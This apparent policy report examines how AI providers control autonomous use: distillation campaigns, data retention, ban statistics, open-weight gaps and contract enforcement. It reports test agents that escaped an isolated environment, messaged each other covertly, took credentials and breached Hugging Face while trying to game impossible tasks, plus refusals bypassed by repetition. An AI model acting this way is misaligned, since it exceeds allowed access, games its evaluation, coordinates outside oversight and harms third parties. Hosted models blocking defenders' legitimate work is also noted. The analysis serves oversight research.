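In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its models' abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Much of this activity targeted the abilities that agents need, such as coding and using tools.

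The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy agent could reach in a day or two. Many of the requests also looked harmless. Anthropic gives an example, similar to prompts it saw, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The company became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

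MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but MiniMax had already collected a great deal. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Bans did not end the copying, because the companies bought access from resellers that replaced banned accounts with new ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. By September, Anthropic had attributed to Alibaba a much larger campaign of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba shifted its traffic to another. Moonshot allegedly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day,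 so no plausible limit on individual accounts would have caught this.

Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban them together. It can also demand identification from suspicious accounts and ban those that don't provide it. Outsiders largely can't check these attributions, because they depend on technical records that only Anthropic and a few partners hold. Anthropic also competes with these companies and cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, though its detailed figures make its basic claims believable.

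According to Anthropic, one criminal used an access key stolen from a legitimate customer to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Disabling a stolen key stops the thief, but it also stops any of the customer's own agents that use it.

### What zero data retention removes

Under a zero-retention contract, a provider doesn't keep a customer's past requests, so it can't compare new requests with earlier ones. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI staff can't review such a customer's content, apart from images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Banks and hospitals want these contracts because they handle other people's confidential information.

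Suppose an agent scans a server on Monday, tries an administrator's password on Tuesday and copies the customer database on Wednesday. With zero retention, a classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but each might pass as routine maintenance, and nobody can connect the three afterwards because the provider hasn't kept the text. The provider presumably keeps billing records, so it might still notice a jump in traffic.

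According to OpenAI's developer documentation, customers need prior approval for zero retention and become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. This shifts monitoring to the customer without ensuring that the customer can do it well.

Anthropic took a stricter approach with Fable 5, requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. Buying through a cloud company doesn't necessarily avoid such a rule. AWS's *Data retention* says that some models on Amazon Bedrock are unavailable until the customer agrees to let AWS keep data and share it with the model's provider.

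Many regulated businesses found this hard to accept. In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | What software can compare | Who handles a flag |
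|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's existing zero retention | Not kept by OpenAI | Nothing beyond one interaction | OpenAI, without the text |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or at OpenAI under the customer's encryption key | Related interactions | OpenAI learns the type and severity; the customer gets the full alert |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | At Anthropic | Activity across time and accounts | Anthropic, whose staff may read flagged text |
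| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud storage, if it chooses | A rolling window of traffic | The customer's staff |

OpenAI's design lets it penalise a customer without reading anything the customer wrote. A customer who wants to appeal can investigate with its own records and decide whether to show them to OpenAI. Anthropic's design leaves the next step to the customer, which works well for a stolen key because the customer wants to catch the thief. It is less clear how well either system would connect accounts belonging to different customers.

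Until its new system is ready, Anthropic is giving eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which leaves them with the protection that Anthropic considers insufficient. Most of these customers are probably low-risk, but someone using a key stolen from one of them would be harder to detect. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the new system will roll out in phases from autumn 2026.

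### Why accurate screening still flags mostly innocent accounts

Screening accounts has the same weakness as vetting applicants for restricted models, but on a much larger scale. Take a provider with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are breaking the rules. Its screening is 99% accurate both ways, so it flags 99% of violators and clears 99% of everyone else. It flags

0.99 × 100 = 99 violators and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 others.

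Only about 1% of the flagged accounts belong to violators. If the provider automatically banned every flagged account, it would ban 101 innocent customers for each violator.

Appeals would correct few of these mistakes unless most innocent customers appealed. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. At that rate, about 350 of the 9,999 innocent customers would appeal, and about 9,650 would stay banned even if reviewers made no errors. Innocent people probably appeal more often than fraudsters, but even if half of them appealed, about 5,000 would still lose their accounts.

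Reviewing every flag before banning anyone is fairer but slower. At ten minutes each, the 10,098 flags would take one person about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, and violators could carry on in the meantime. A second automated check would leave fewer flags to review. If it is also 99% accurate and makes its mistakes independently, 98 violators and 100 others would remain, few enough for people to investigate. But two classifiers that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes, so it helps to use a different kind of evidence, such as payment records and links between accounts.

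Automatic bans make more sense for common violations. If 200,000 of the million accounts were fakes created in bulk, the same screening would catch 198,000 of them and wrongly flag 8,000 others, so 96% of its flags would be correct. A provider could reasonably ban fake accounts automatically but have a person examine suspected espionage. When the provider must act before anyone can review the account, slowing it down or pausing its riskiest tools harms an innocent customer less than a ban.

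### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes more about its bans than OpenAI does. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its successor, *System Trust and Reporting*. *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign site by No AI Lockout, also lists the appeal figures for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
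|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. The company may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. Some of the reversals may also have come from appeals filed in the previous period.

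Networks of fake accounts probably explain much of the increase in bans, given what Anthropic has reported about resellers, but its totals do not separate those bans from others. The totals may also now count more kinds of violations. In August 2025 the page described enforcement against violations of the usage policy, and the January 2026 edition added the terms of service and the rules on supported countries.

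The 42,000 reversals are the minimum number of mistakes in the latest period. If all bans had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes, which is almost certainly too high because most fraudsters don't appeal. Anthropic would need to review a random sample of bans that nobody appealed to narrow this range.

Anthropic also doesn't publish the number of active accounts, so outsiders can't tell what share it bans. It doesn't say how many bans were automatic, how many followed a warning or how many involved agents. The total number of bans therefore can't show whether Anthropic is getting better at controlling autonomous use.

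OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals. It does say that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports to the US clearing house and received 794 government requests for user data. OpenAI publishes some enforcement data for the EU, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* notes that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions. The EU data cover services including ChatGPT and Sora but not the API, through which most developers would run their own agents.

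OpenAI's threat reports describe cases in detail rather than giving totals. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. A network can be any size, so this figure is not comparable with Anthropic's count of accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned accounts but doesn't give the size of either. Both companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its own are not typical misuse.

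### What outsiders can verify

Outside researchers can test some parts of enforcement. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened a ChatGPT account in the name of a 13-year-old girl and used OpenAI's form to report harmful responses. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* gives the result in its title. That is poor performance for a reporting system, but it is little evidence of how well OpenAI monitors agents, because their outputs may never reach anyone who would report them.

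Other organisations can also check the technical details in threat reports. Anthropic published web addresses and other traces from several operations, which security teams can look for in their own records. Microsoft had independently described how one of the Russian espionage operations in Anthropic's September report stole data and delivered malware. Such confirmation supports the claim that an attack happened, but it can't show how many similar attacks Anthropic missed.

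Regulators may learn more about how ChatGPT works, because the European Commission gained powers to investigate the service when it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026. OpenAI has four months to meet the additional obligations, according to Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). The obligations concern risks such as illegal content and harm to children. The designation covers ChatGPT but not agents that other companies build on OpenAI's API.

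An auditor with access to a provider's records could estimate wrongful bans fairly easily. If 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen bans were mistakes, the true rate would probably be between 1% and 3%. Missed violations are harder to measure. If one account in 10,000 is breaking the rules, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged accounts will probably contain no violators. The auditor would do better to set up test accounts, with the provider's permission, and have agents simulate attacks on computers built for the purpose. The most useful result would be how many steps each agent completed before the provider stopped it.

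## Checking which autonomous uses the controls do not reach

A provider can screen an agent's requests, slow them down or ban the agent's owner only if those requests reach its servers from a customer's account. Four questions help to find agents that escape these controls, wholly or partly:

1. Can the user run the model without its developer's servers?
2. Does the user reach the model through a reseller or a cloud company?
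3. Is the provider running the agent itself?
4. Could the user take a refused request to a different model?

### Open-weight models

If the small firm downloads an open-weight model and runs its office-supplies agent on its own computer, it has no account to lose and no rate limit, and the model's developer never receives the firm's emails. Only the licence still applies, and the licences of several leading models impose very few conditions. Epoch AI, a research group, classes GLM-5, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b as unrestricted, but Google's Gemma 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted in use.

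The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to Machine Heart's *Hugging Face Funds 6‑Hour Free Compute for GLM‑5.2*. That licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice. A firm could let GLM-5.2 reject job applicants without human supervision and still comply with the licence, though employment law would still apply. A stricter licence would be hard to enforce, because the developer receives no record of what a model does on a private machine.

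Nobody can switch such a model off either, because the developer can't recall the copies. The model may still refuse some requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking abilities, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a user who has the weights can often train the refusals away. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without retraining the model, by repeating the request a few times.

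Running costs are also a weaker limit. One of AISI's simulated attacks, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A $500 monthly cap would cover five runs with Opus or about 420 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far into the simulated network.

Many people run open-weight models through hosting companies instead of buying the hardware. A host can set its own terms and ban customers, but a banned customer can use the same model through another host.

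How much this gap matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates, and AISI has made its own:

| Published | Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
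| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, while AISI's fell from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. The estimates also depend on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private figure may be more accurate.

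A model half a year behind the frontier can still do serious damage. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model for hacking, security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. No provider could have stopped a criminal from doing the same. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the US government's voluntary reviews of frontier models for hacking risk leave out open models.

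### Resale and cloud channels

OpenAI's approval rule for model-access intermediaries applies if third parties can "directly access" its models. The rule clearly covers a router that passes each customer's prompt to whichever model they name. A furniture shop's chatbot is clearly exempt because the model only powers a feature.

The rule is harder to apply to a platform where customers build agents by writing the instructions and connecting the tools. The customers decide almost everything the model does, which looks like direct access, but the platform could argue that the model powers its agent-building feature. OpenAI may know nothing about the people who own the agents, so it has good reason to want approval in such cases, and a cautious operator would ask for it before launching.

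Anthropic's usage policy has no equivalent approval rule. It allows authorised resellers but bans reselling or proxying Claude "through unauthorized means", which includes disguising the product that sends the requests. Both companies' rules give them clear grounds for cutting off a reseller, but dishonest resellers, like those behind the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic banned, can operate without seeking authorisation.

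Cloud companies are authorised sellers, and the gap there concerns who monitors the customer. Ansari found that the answer varies between clouds:

- **Google** logs prompts and responses for 60 days when customers use certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos and Fable, whatever the model's developer does. It also scans images sent to Anthropic's models for suspected child sexual abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filters.
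- **Amazon** sells a filter called Guardrails that customers configure themselves, and keeps records that help them audit their own use. For some models it also requires customers to let it share data with the developer.
- **Microsoft** was outside Ansari's comparison, on the grounds that its service is essentially OpenAI's with Microsoft's business controls around it. That makes similar technical controls likely, but it doesn't settle which company's staff would investigate a suspicious agent.

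A customer on Google's cloud therefore faces two sets of safeguards, and Anthropic cannot turn off Google's. But using several clouds can hide an operation. If someone splits an agent's work between Anthropic, Amazon and Google, each company's logs hold about a third of it. Unless the companies share information, they may all miss the pattern, and a customer banned by one may still have accounts with the other two.

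### The provider's own agents

Terms of service bind customers. OpenAI's service terms govern "your use of the Services", but no customer is involved when OpenAI runs an agent for its own research. Read literally, Anthropic's usage policy covers its own staff, because it applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products. But Anthropic enforces the policy itself and can authorise exceptions to several of its rules, so outsiders can't rely on it to restrain the company.

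In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that screen customers' requests, according to OpenAI (2026). The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out, took credentials and reached some of Hugging Face's internal data.

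METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of what the agents did. Two staff members and a contractor from METR, an independent evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had first said that they broke in to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

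The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions the report points out. The exact counts may therefore be slightly off, but the main finding, that hundreds of agents took part, seems reliable.

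A customer who tried this would have faced several of the controls described so far. OpenAI's usage policies ban breaking into other people's systems, its classifiers might have blocked the requests, and its highest standard tier supports only about 200 busy agents at once. For its own test, OpenAI relied on the isolated environment and its staff noticing trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack began.

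Other providers have the same gap. Anthropic and Meta later said that their own AI systems had also gone rogue, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Anyone assessing a provider's controls should therefore ask what limits apply to its internal agents, who can stop them and whether anyone outside the company checks.

### Users who switch after a refusal

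Hugging Face's staff ran into the fourth gap while investigating the break-in. They wanted AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. They first tried hosted models, which blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The switch also avoided sending stolen credentials to another company.

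Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it when it wrote that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". The attackers turned out to be the provider's own agents, working without the classifiers that apply to customers. Safeguards on hosted models also delayed Hugging Face's response. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, but a company under attack can't wait days or weeks for approval. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test an open-weight model before they need one, but says it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

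An attacker can switch just as easily. Suppose five providers each refuse a harmful request 90% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least one complies is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Real refusals are probably correlated, because different companies' filters will often catch the same requests, so the true figure would be lower. But a persistent user needs only one model that complies, so strict safeguards at four companies do little to stop that user if a fifth offers a capable model with lax safeguards.

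Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues from the case that a defence which stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The incident supports Delangue on one point, since an open model did help the defenders. But it is weak evidence about the overall balance between attackers and defenders, because the victim was an AI company with its own hardware and expertise.

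### How Ansari rated the available controls

Ansari's study of 20 mechanisms for governing models in use gives a broader picture of which users the controls can handle. Each mechanism got a readiness rating from 1 to 4:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A major provider already has a commercial version in production | 15 |
| 2 | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling | 2 |
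| 3 | Key parts are missing and need five to ten years of research | 2 |
| 4 | The idea exists only on paper | 1 |

When in doubt, Ansari chose the less ready rating. But a rating of 1 means only that the basic technology is for sale. For example, checking which account sent a request counts as ready, even though it falls well short of full know-your-customer (KYC) verification.

Ansari then asked whether each mechanism would work against particular adversaries. A user sends requests to someone else's system, while a deployer runs the system that serves the model. The table gives the number of mechanisms, out of 20, that Ansari rated adequate:

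| Adversary's resources | Against a user | Against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

The count is zero because a state can run a model on its own computers, where a provider's meters, filters and permissions have no effect. Ansari rated 17 mechanisms inadequate against such a deployer and three partly adequate: hardware that proves which model ran, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool requests, and rate limits. Ansari bases the rating for rate limits on the argument that a deployer must still go through a provider's platform to reach commercial scale. That rating seems generous, because a state with an open-weight model and enough chips would not need the platform.

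The second rater who checked seven of Ansari's readiness ratings agreed on five and was one point more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted for more and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Seven mechanisms are too few for either figure to be precise, and only Ansari rated the mechanisms against adversaries. Ansari also rated each mechanism separately, so the table can't show how well several would work together.

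### Whom the controls still affect

In the evidence above, AISI and Epoch AI both still measured a lag of months for freely available models, so it goes too far to conclude, as some people do, that restricting access is no longer worthwhile. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) draws that conclusion about hacking, arguing that freely available models have closed the gap.

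The lag protects people only from harms that need a better model than anyone can download. Downloadable models can already write fraudulent emails, so a fraudster who loses a hosted account can carry on the same day, and the controls are at most an inconvenience. Finding and exploiting flaws as well as the best hosted models do still requires a better model than anyone can download, so here the lag gives defenders what AISI calls "preparation time". Six to seven months is roughly three times the head start that Project Glasswing's partners had, and defenders can fix a great deal in that time if they use it. But AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

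The controls also affect everyone who prefers a hosted model, including the makers of nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index. A company that wants a supported product is unlikely to build its own just to avoid reviewing its hiring decisions. Unskilled abusers often lack the hardware or patience to run a large model themselves. Even the state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 could have downloaded a model but chose Claude Code, which let Anthropic detect the campaign and warn defenders.

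Terms of service and access tiers do not limit a provider's own agents. Its staff run the most capable models before any customer can, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

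## Enforcing the terms in court

If a customer's agent breaks a provider's terms, the provider can sue the customer for breach of contract as well as close the account. Suppose a recruitment firm builds an agent on OpenAI's API and lets it reject job applicants without human review, which OpenAI's usage policies forbid. To win, OpenAI would have to show that the firm agreed to a contract, had notice of the rule and broke it, and that the breach caused a loss that a court or arbitrator can remedy. Agreement and notice are usually easy to prove, but OpenAI would struggle to show much loss.

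*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reports that, as of December 2024, no model provider had sought damages or an injunction (a court order to stop) over its terms of use. The most useful rulings come from disputes over websites' terms, and they apply only partly to AI providers' terms.

### What the provider has to show

Most US courts hold users to a website's terms if the site gave them reasonable notice, for example through a conspicuous link. A business that signs up for OpenAI's API would find it even harder to deny that it agreed, because OpenAI's *Business Terms* state that signing up means accepting them, and they incorporate the usage policies. (These terms are undated, and OpenAI's current service terms refer to a Services Agreement instead, so some details may have changed.) To enforce a recently added rule, OpenAI would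 also need to show that the business had notice of the new version.

A provider has no contract with someone who never dealt with it. In *Meta v. Bright Data*, a California court rejected Meta's claim against a company that collected data from Facebook and Instagram, because the company could reach the public pages without logging in. Anthropic would have a similar problem with people who use Claude through an unauthorised reseller, since they may never have seen Anthropic's terms. It could sue the reseller if it could identify them.

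Breaches of rules about human review are harder to prove because a provider can't observe that review from its servers. If OpenAI sued, it could demand the firm's internal records, but it would need some reason to suspect a breach before suing.

Contract damages normally compensate the claimant for its own losses. The people harmed in this case are the rejected applicants, while OpenAI has been earning fees from the agent. OpenAI could claim the cost of its investigation, which is probably small, and perhaps some damage to its reputation, which is hard to value. An injunction would be easier to justify, but OpenAI can stop the firm's conduct itself by closing the account.

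### Termination, liability caps and indemnities

Under the *Business Terms*, OpenAI may suspend or terminate access for "repeated or material violations" of its policies, or to prevent a credible risk of harm. It promises to make reasonable efforts to warn the customer and allow time to fix the problem first. OpenAI doesn't have to prove a loss or go to court before cutting off access, so a customer who objects has to start the legal dispute.

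The same contract limits the damages OpenAI could recover. Neither side can normally claim indirect losses such as lost profits, but OpenAI can if the customer breaks the restrictions on use. Even then, the contract caps the customer's total liability at what it paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or indemnities against third parties' claims.

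If the recruitment firm paid OpenAI $20,000 over the year, the effect would be roughly this:

| What happens | Most that the firm would owe OpenAI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI itself loses $300,000, and the firm was merely careless | $20,000 |
| OpenAI itself loses $300,000, and the firm knowingly ignored the rule | $300,000, if that counts as wilful misconduct |
| Rejected applicants sue OpenAI over the agent and win $300,000 | $300,000, plus reasonable legal fees |

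The indemnity is worth far more to OpenAI than an ordinary claim for damages because it moves the cost of a harmful agent to the customer. This works only if the customer can pay, and a small firm that owes $300,000 may go bankrupt.

Most claims under OpenAI's terms have to go to private arbitration, after up to 60 days of trying to settle. OpenAI can still ask a court for an injunction against unauthorised use or abuse. If other providers' contracts work the same way, disputes over damages may produce few public rulings.

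### Why rules about outputs are weak

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, mainly attack rules that restrict what people do with a model's outputs or weights. For example, providers commonly forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models.

The argument that these terms are hard to enforce starts with copyright ownership. US copyright protects work by human authors, so the provider probably has no copyright in the text a model produces, and providers usually assign customers any rights they do have in it. Model weights may not qualify for copyright either, because they are produced by an automated process and are mostly functional. That is a particular problem for open-weight licences, because the provider can't close a user's account if they break the terms.

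Without copyright, the provider has to rely on contract law, which in the US is state law. Federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state law in two situations. Express preemption applies when a state-law claim protects rights equivalent to copyright. To decide this, most courts ask whether the claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a claim about copying. Conflict preemption applies when enforcing state law would obstruct the purposes of federal law.

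Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright. Genius, a site where fans transcribe song lyrics, later claimed that Google had breached the site's terms by copying the transcriptions, but another appeals court rejected the claim in 2022. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim duplicated the control that copyright gives owners. Henderson and Lemley consider an AI provider whose competitor trains on its outputs to be in almost exactly the same position as Genius.

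In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup used conflict preemption against claims that X, formerly Twitter, had brought over the collection and sale of public posts. He gave three reasons:

1. X's users had given it only a non-exclusive licence to their posts, so X had no right to exclude others from copying them.
2. Enforcing X's terms would have removed the defence of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.
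3. X was trying to control material that Congress had left free for anyone to use, such as user names and counts of likes.

All three reasons apply fairly well to a ban on training with outputs. The second is particularly awkward for AI companies, because many claim fair use when they train on other people's websites. Terms that give customers access only if they promise not to compete may also raise problems under antitrust law.

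A provider has some good replies. Alsup's decision comes from a trial court and does not bind other judges. In 2017, the law professor Guy Rub counted five federal appeals courts that side with *ProCD*, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Henderson and Lemley think the trend has since begun to reverse, but they list the Ninth Circuit only as "perhaps" part of that reversal. A provider could also point out that its customers create accounts and usually pay for what they get, so it isn't restricting access to public posts.

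Even a provider that won this argument could enforce the contract only against people who agreed to it. If a customer posts a million of Claude's answers online and a stranger trains a model on them, the stranger has not breached a contract with Anthropic.

### Rules about conduct and access

Most of the rules on autonomous use concern conduct, such as the requirement to review hiring decisions or the ban on using an agent to commit fraud. These rules are much less vulnerable to preemption because they don't depend on who may copy a text. Henderson and Lemley accept that courts may find the extra element needed to avoid preemption in a rule about the purpose or effects of a use. They imagine OpenAI suing a group that used ChatGPT to run a disinformation campaign, and argue that OpenAI could object to the harmful use and its own resulting losses, whoever owned the text. Alsup likewise thought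 that state privacy laws would escape preemption. But Henderson and Lemley warn that his reasoning could still threaten some of the conduct rules if other courts adopted it broadly.

The paper's title therefore overstates the problem for agents. The hiring rule is probably valid, but a breach costs OpenAI little. By contrast, a ban on training rival models may be unenforceable, even though copying could cost a provider a lot of money.

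Providers can avoid this problem by enforcing their rules about access. Anthropic, for example, accused Chinese companies of copying its models. It could base a claim against them on the fake accounts and the evasion of its bans, without relying on what they did with the outputs.

A dispute between the data company hiQ and LinkedIn suggests that providers could enforce their terms in court. The Ninth Circuit held that collecting public profiles was not unauthorised access under federal hacking law. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction. The parties agreed to that judgment, so it is weak evidence of what a court would award. A foreign company might also ignore a US order.

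### Amazon v. Perplexity

Websites have their own terms, and an agent may break those even if it complies with its provider's terms. Amazon's case against Perplexity is the leading US example. The assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet, can shop for the user. It takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's own browser sends every request to Amazon.

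Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity went ahead anyway and declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, where the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for its activity on Facebook. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

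The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The appeals court held that Perplexity's assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user was the one who accessed Amazon. It was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an agent. On 10 September it left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

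The court ruled only on the CFAA and the California law, on the facts before it. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and in a footnote it preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms with users. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the ruling but thinks Perplexity may still face legal trouble. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman notes that Ticketmaster won a case in 2007 against a company whose software helped brokers buy tickets. That case suggests Amazon might still win against Perplexity on another legal theory.

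Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that evidence from its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The appeals court's decision depended heavily on which computers contacted Amazon, so different facts about that could change the result.

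The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Meta's agent, Muse. Shoppers saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse.

How a company builds its agent may decide whether the Perplexity ruling protects the company. Ropes & Gray advise that an agent that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers may fare worse. By that reasoning, Claude in Chrome, which works in the user's own browser, resembles Comet, while Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which browse from the cloud, seem less likely to be protected. The ruling would then favor agents that work in the user's own browser, even though a separate browser protects users better against prompt injection.

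The ruling helps a model provider suing its own customer mainly because it treats the agent as the user's tool. It may also expose users to two contract claims. Someone who uses a Claude agent on Amazon after being told to stop might breach Amazon's conditions, and probably also Anthropic's ban on circumventing other platforms' terms.

### Computer-misuse claims against customers

A provider can't easily treat a violation of its usage policy as hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their authorised access when they obtain information they are allowed to access, even for an improper purpose. The recruitment firm had a valid account and used the model it had paid for, so its failure to review rejections is at most a breach of contract.

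The CFAA claim is stronger against someone who returns under a false name after a ban or uses a stolen key. Neither has permission to use the service, and in *Power Ventures* the company had continued after Facebook told it to stop. A provider would also need to show at least $5,000 in damages, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Investigating a large network of fake accounts could easily cost that much. Henderson and Lemley still expect the CFAA to be of little help to model providers in general.

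### When the agent does something nobody asked for

Suppose the office-supplies agent, told only to find the cheapest paper, breaks into a supplier's database to read its wholesale prices. The firm never wanted this and could not have predicted it.

The provider probably has the better argument that the firm broke the contract. A party that breaks a contractual promise is usually in breach even if it was careful. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make customers responsible for "all activities that occur under your account" and, regardless of the customer's intent, forbid using the service "in a manner that violates" its policies. The firm could reply that it used the service to compare prices and that the model did the hacking. That reply is weaker if a court treats the agent as a tool, although the Ninth Circuit was interpreting a criminal statute, not a contract.

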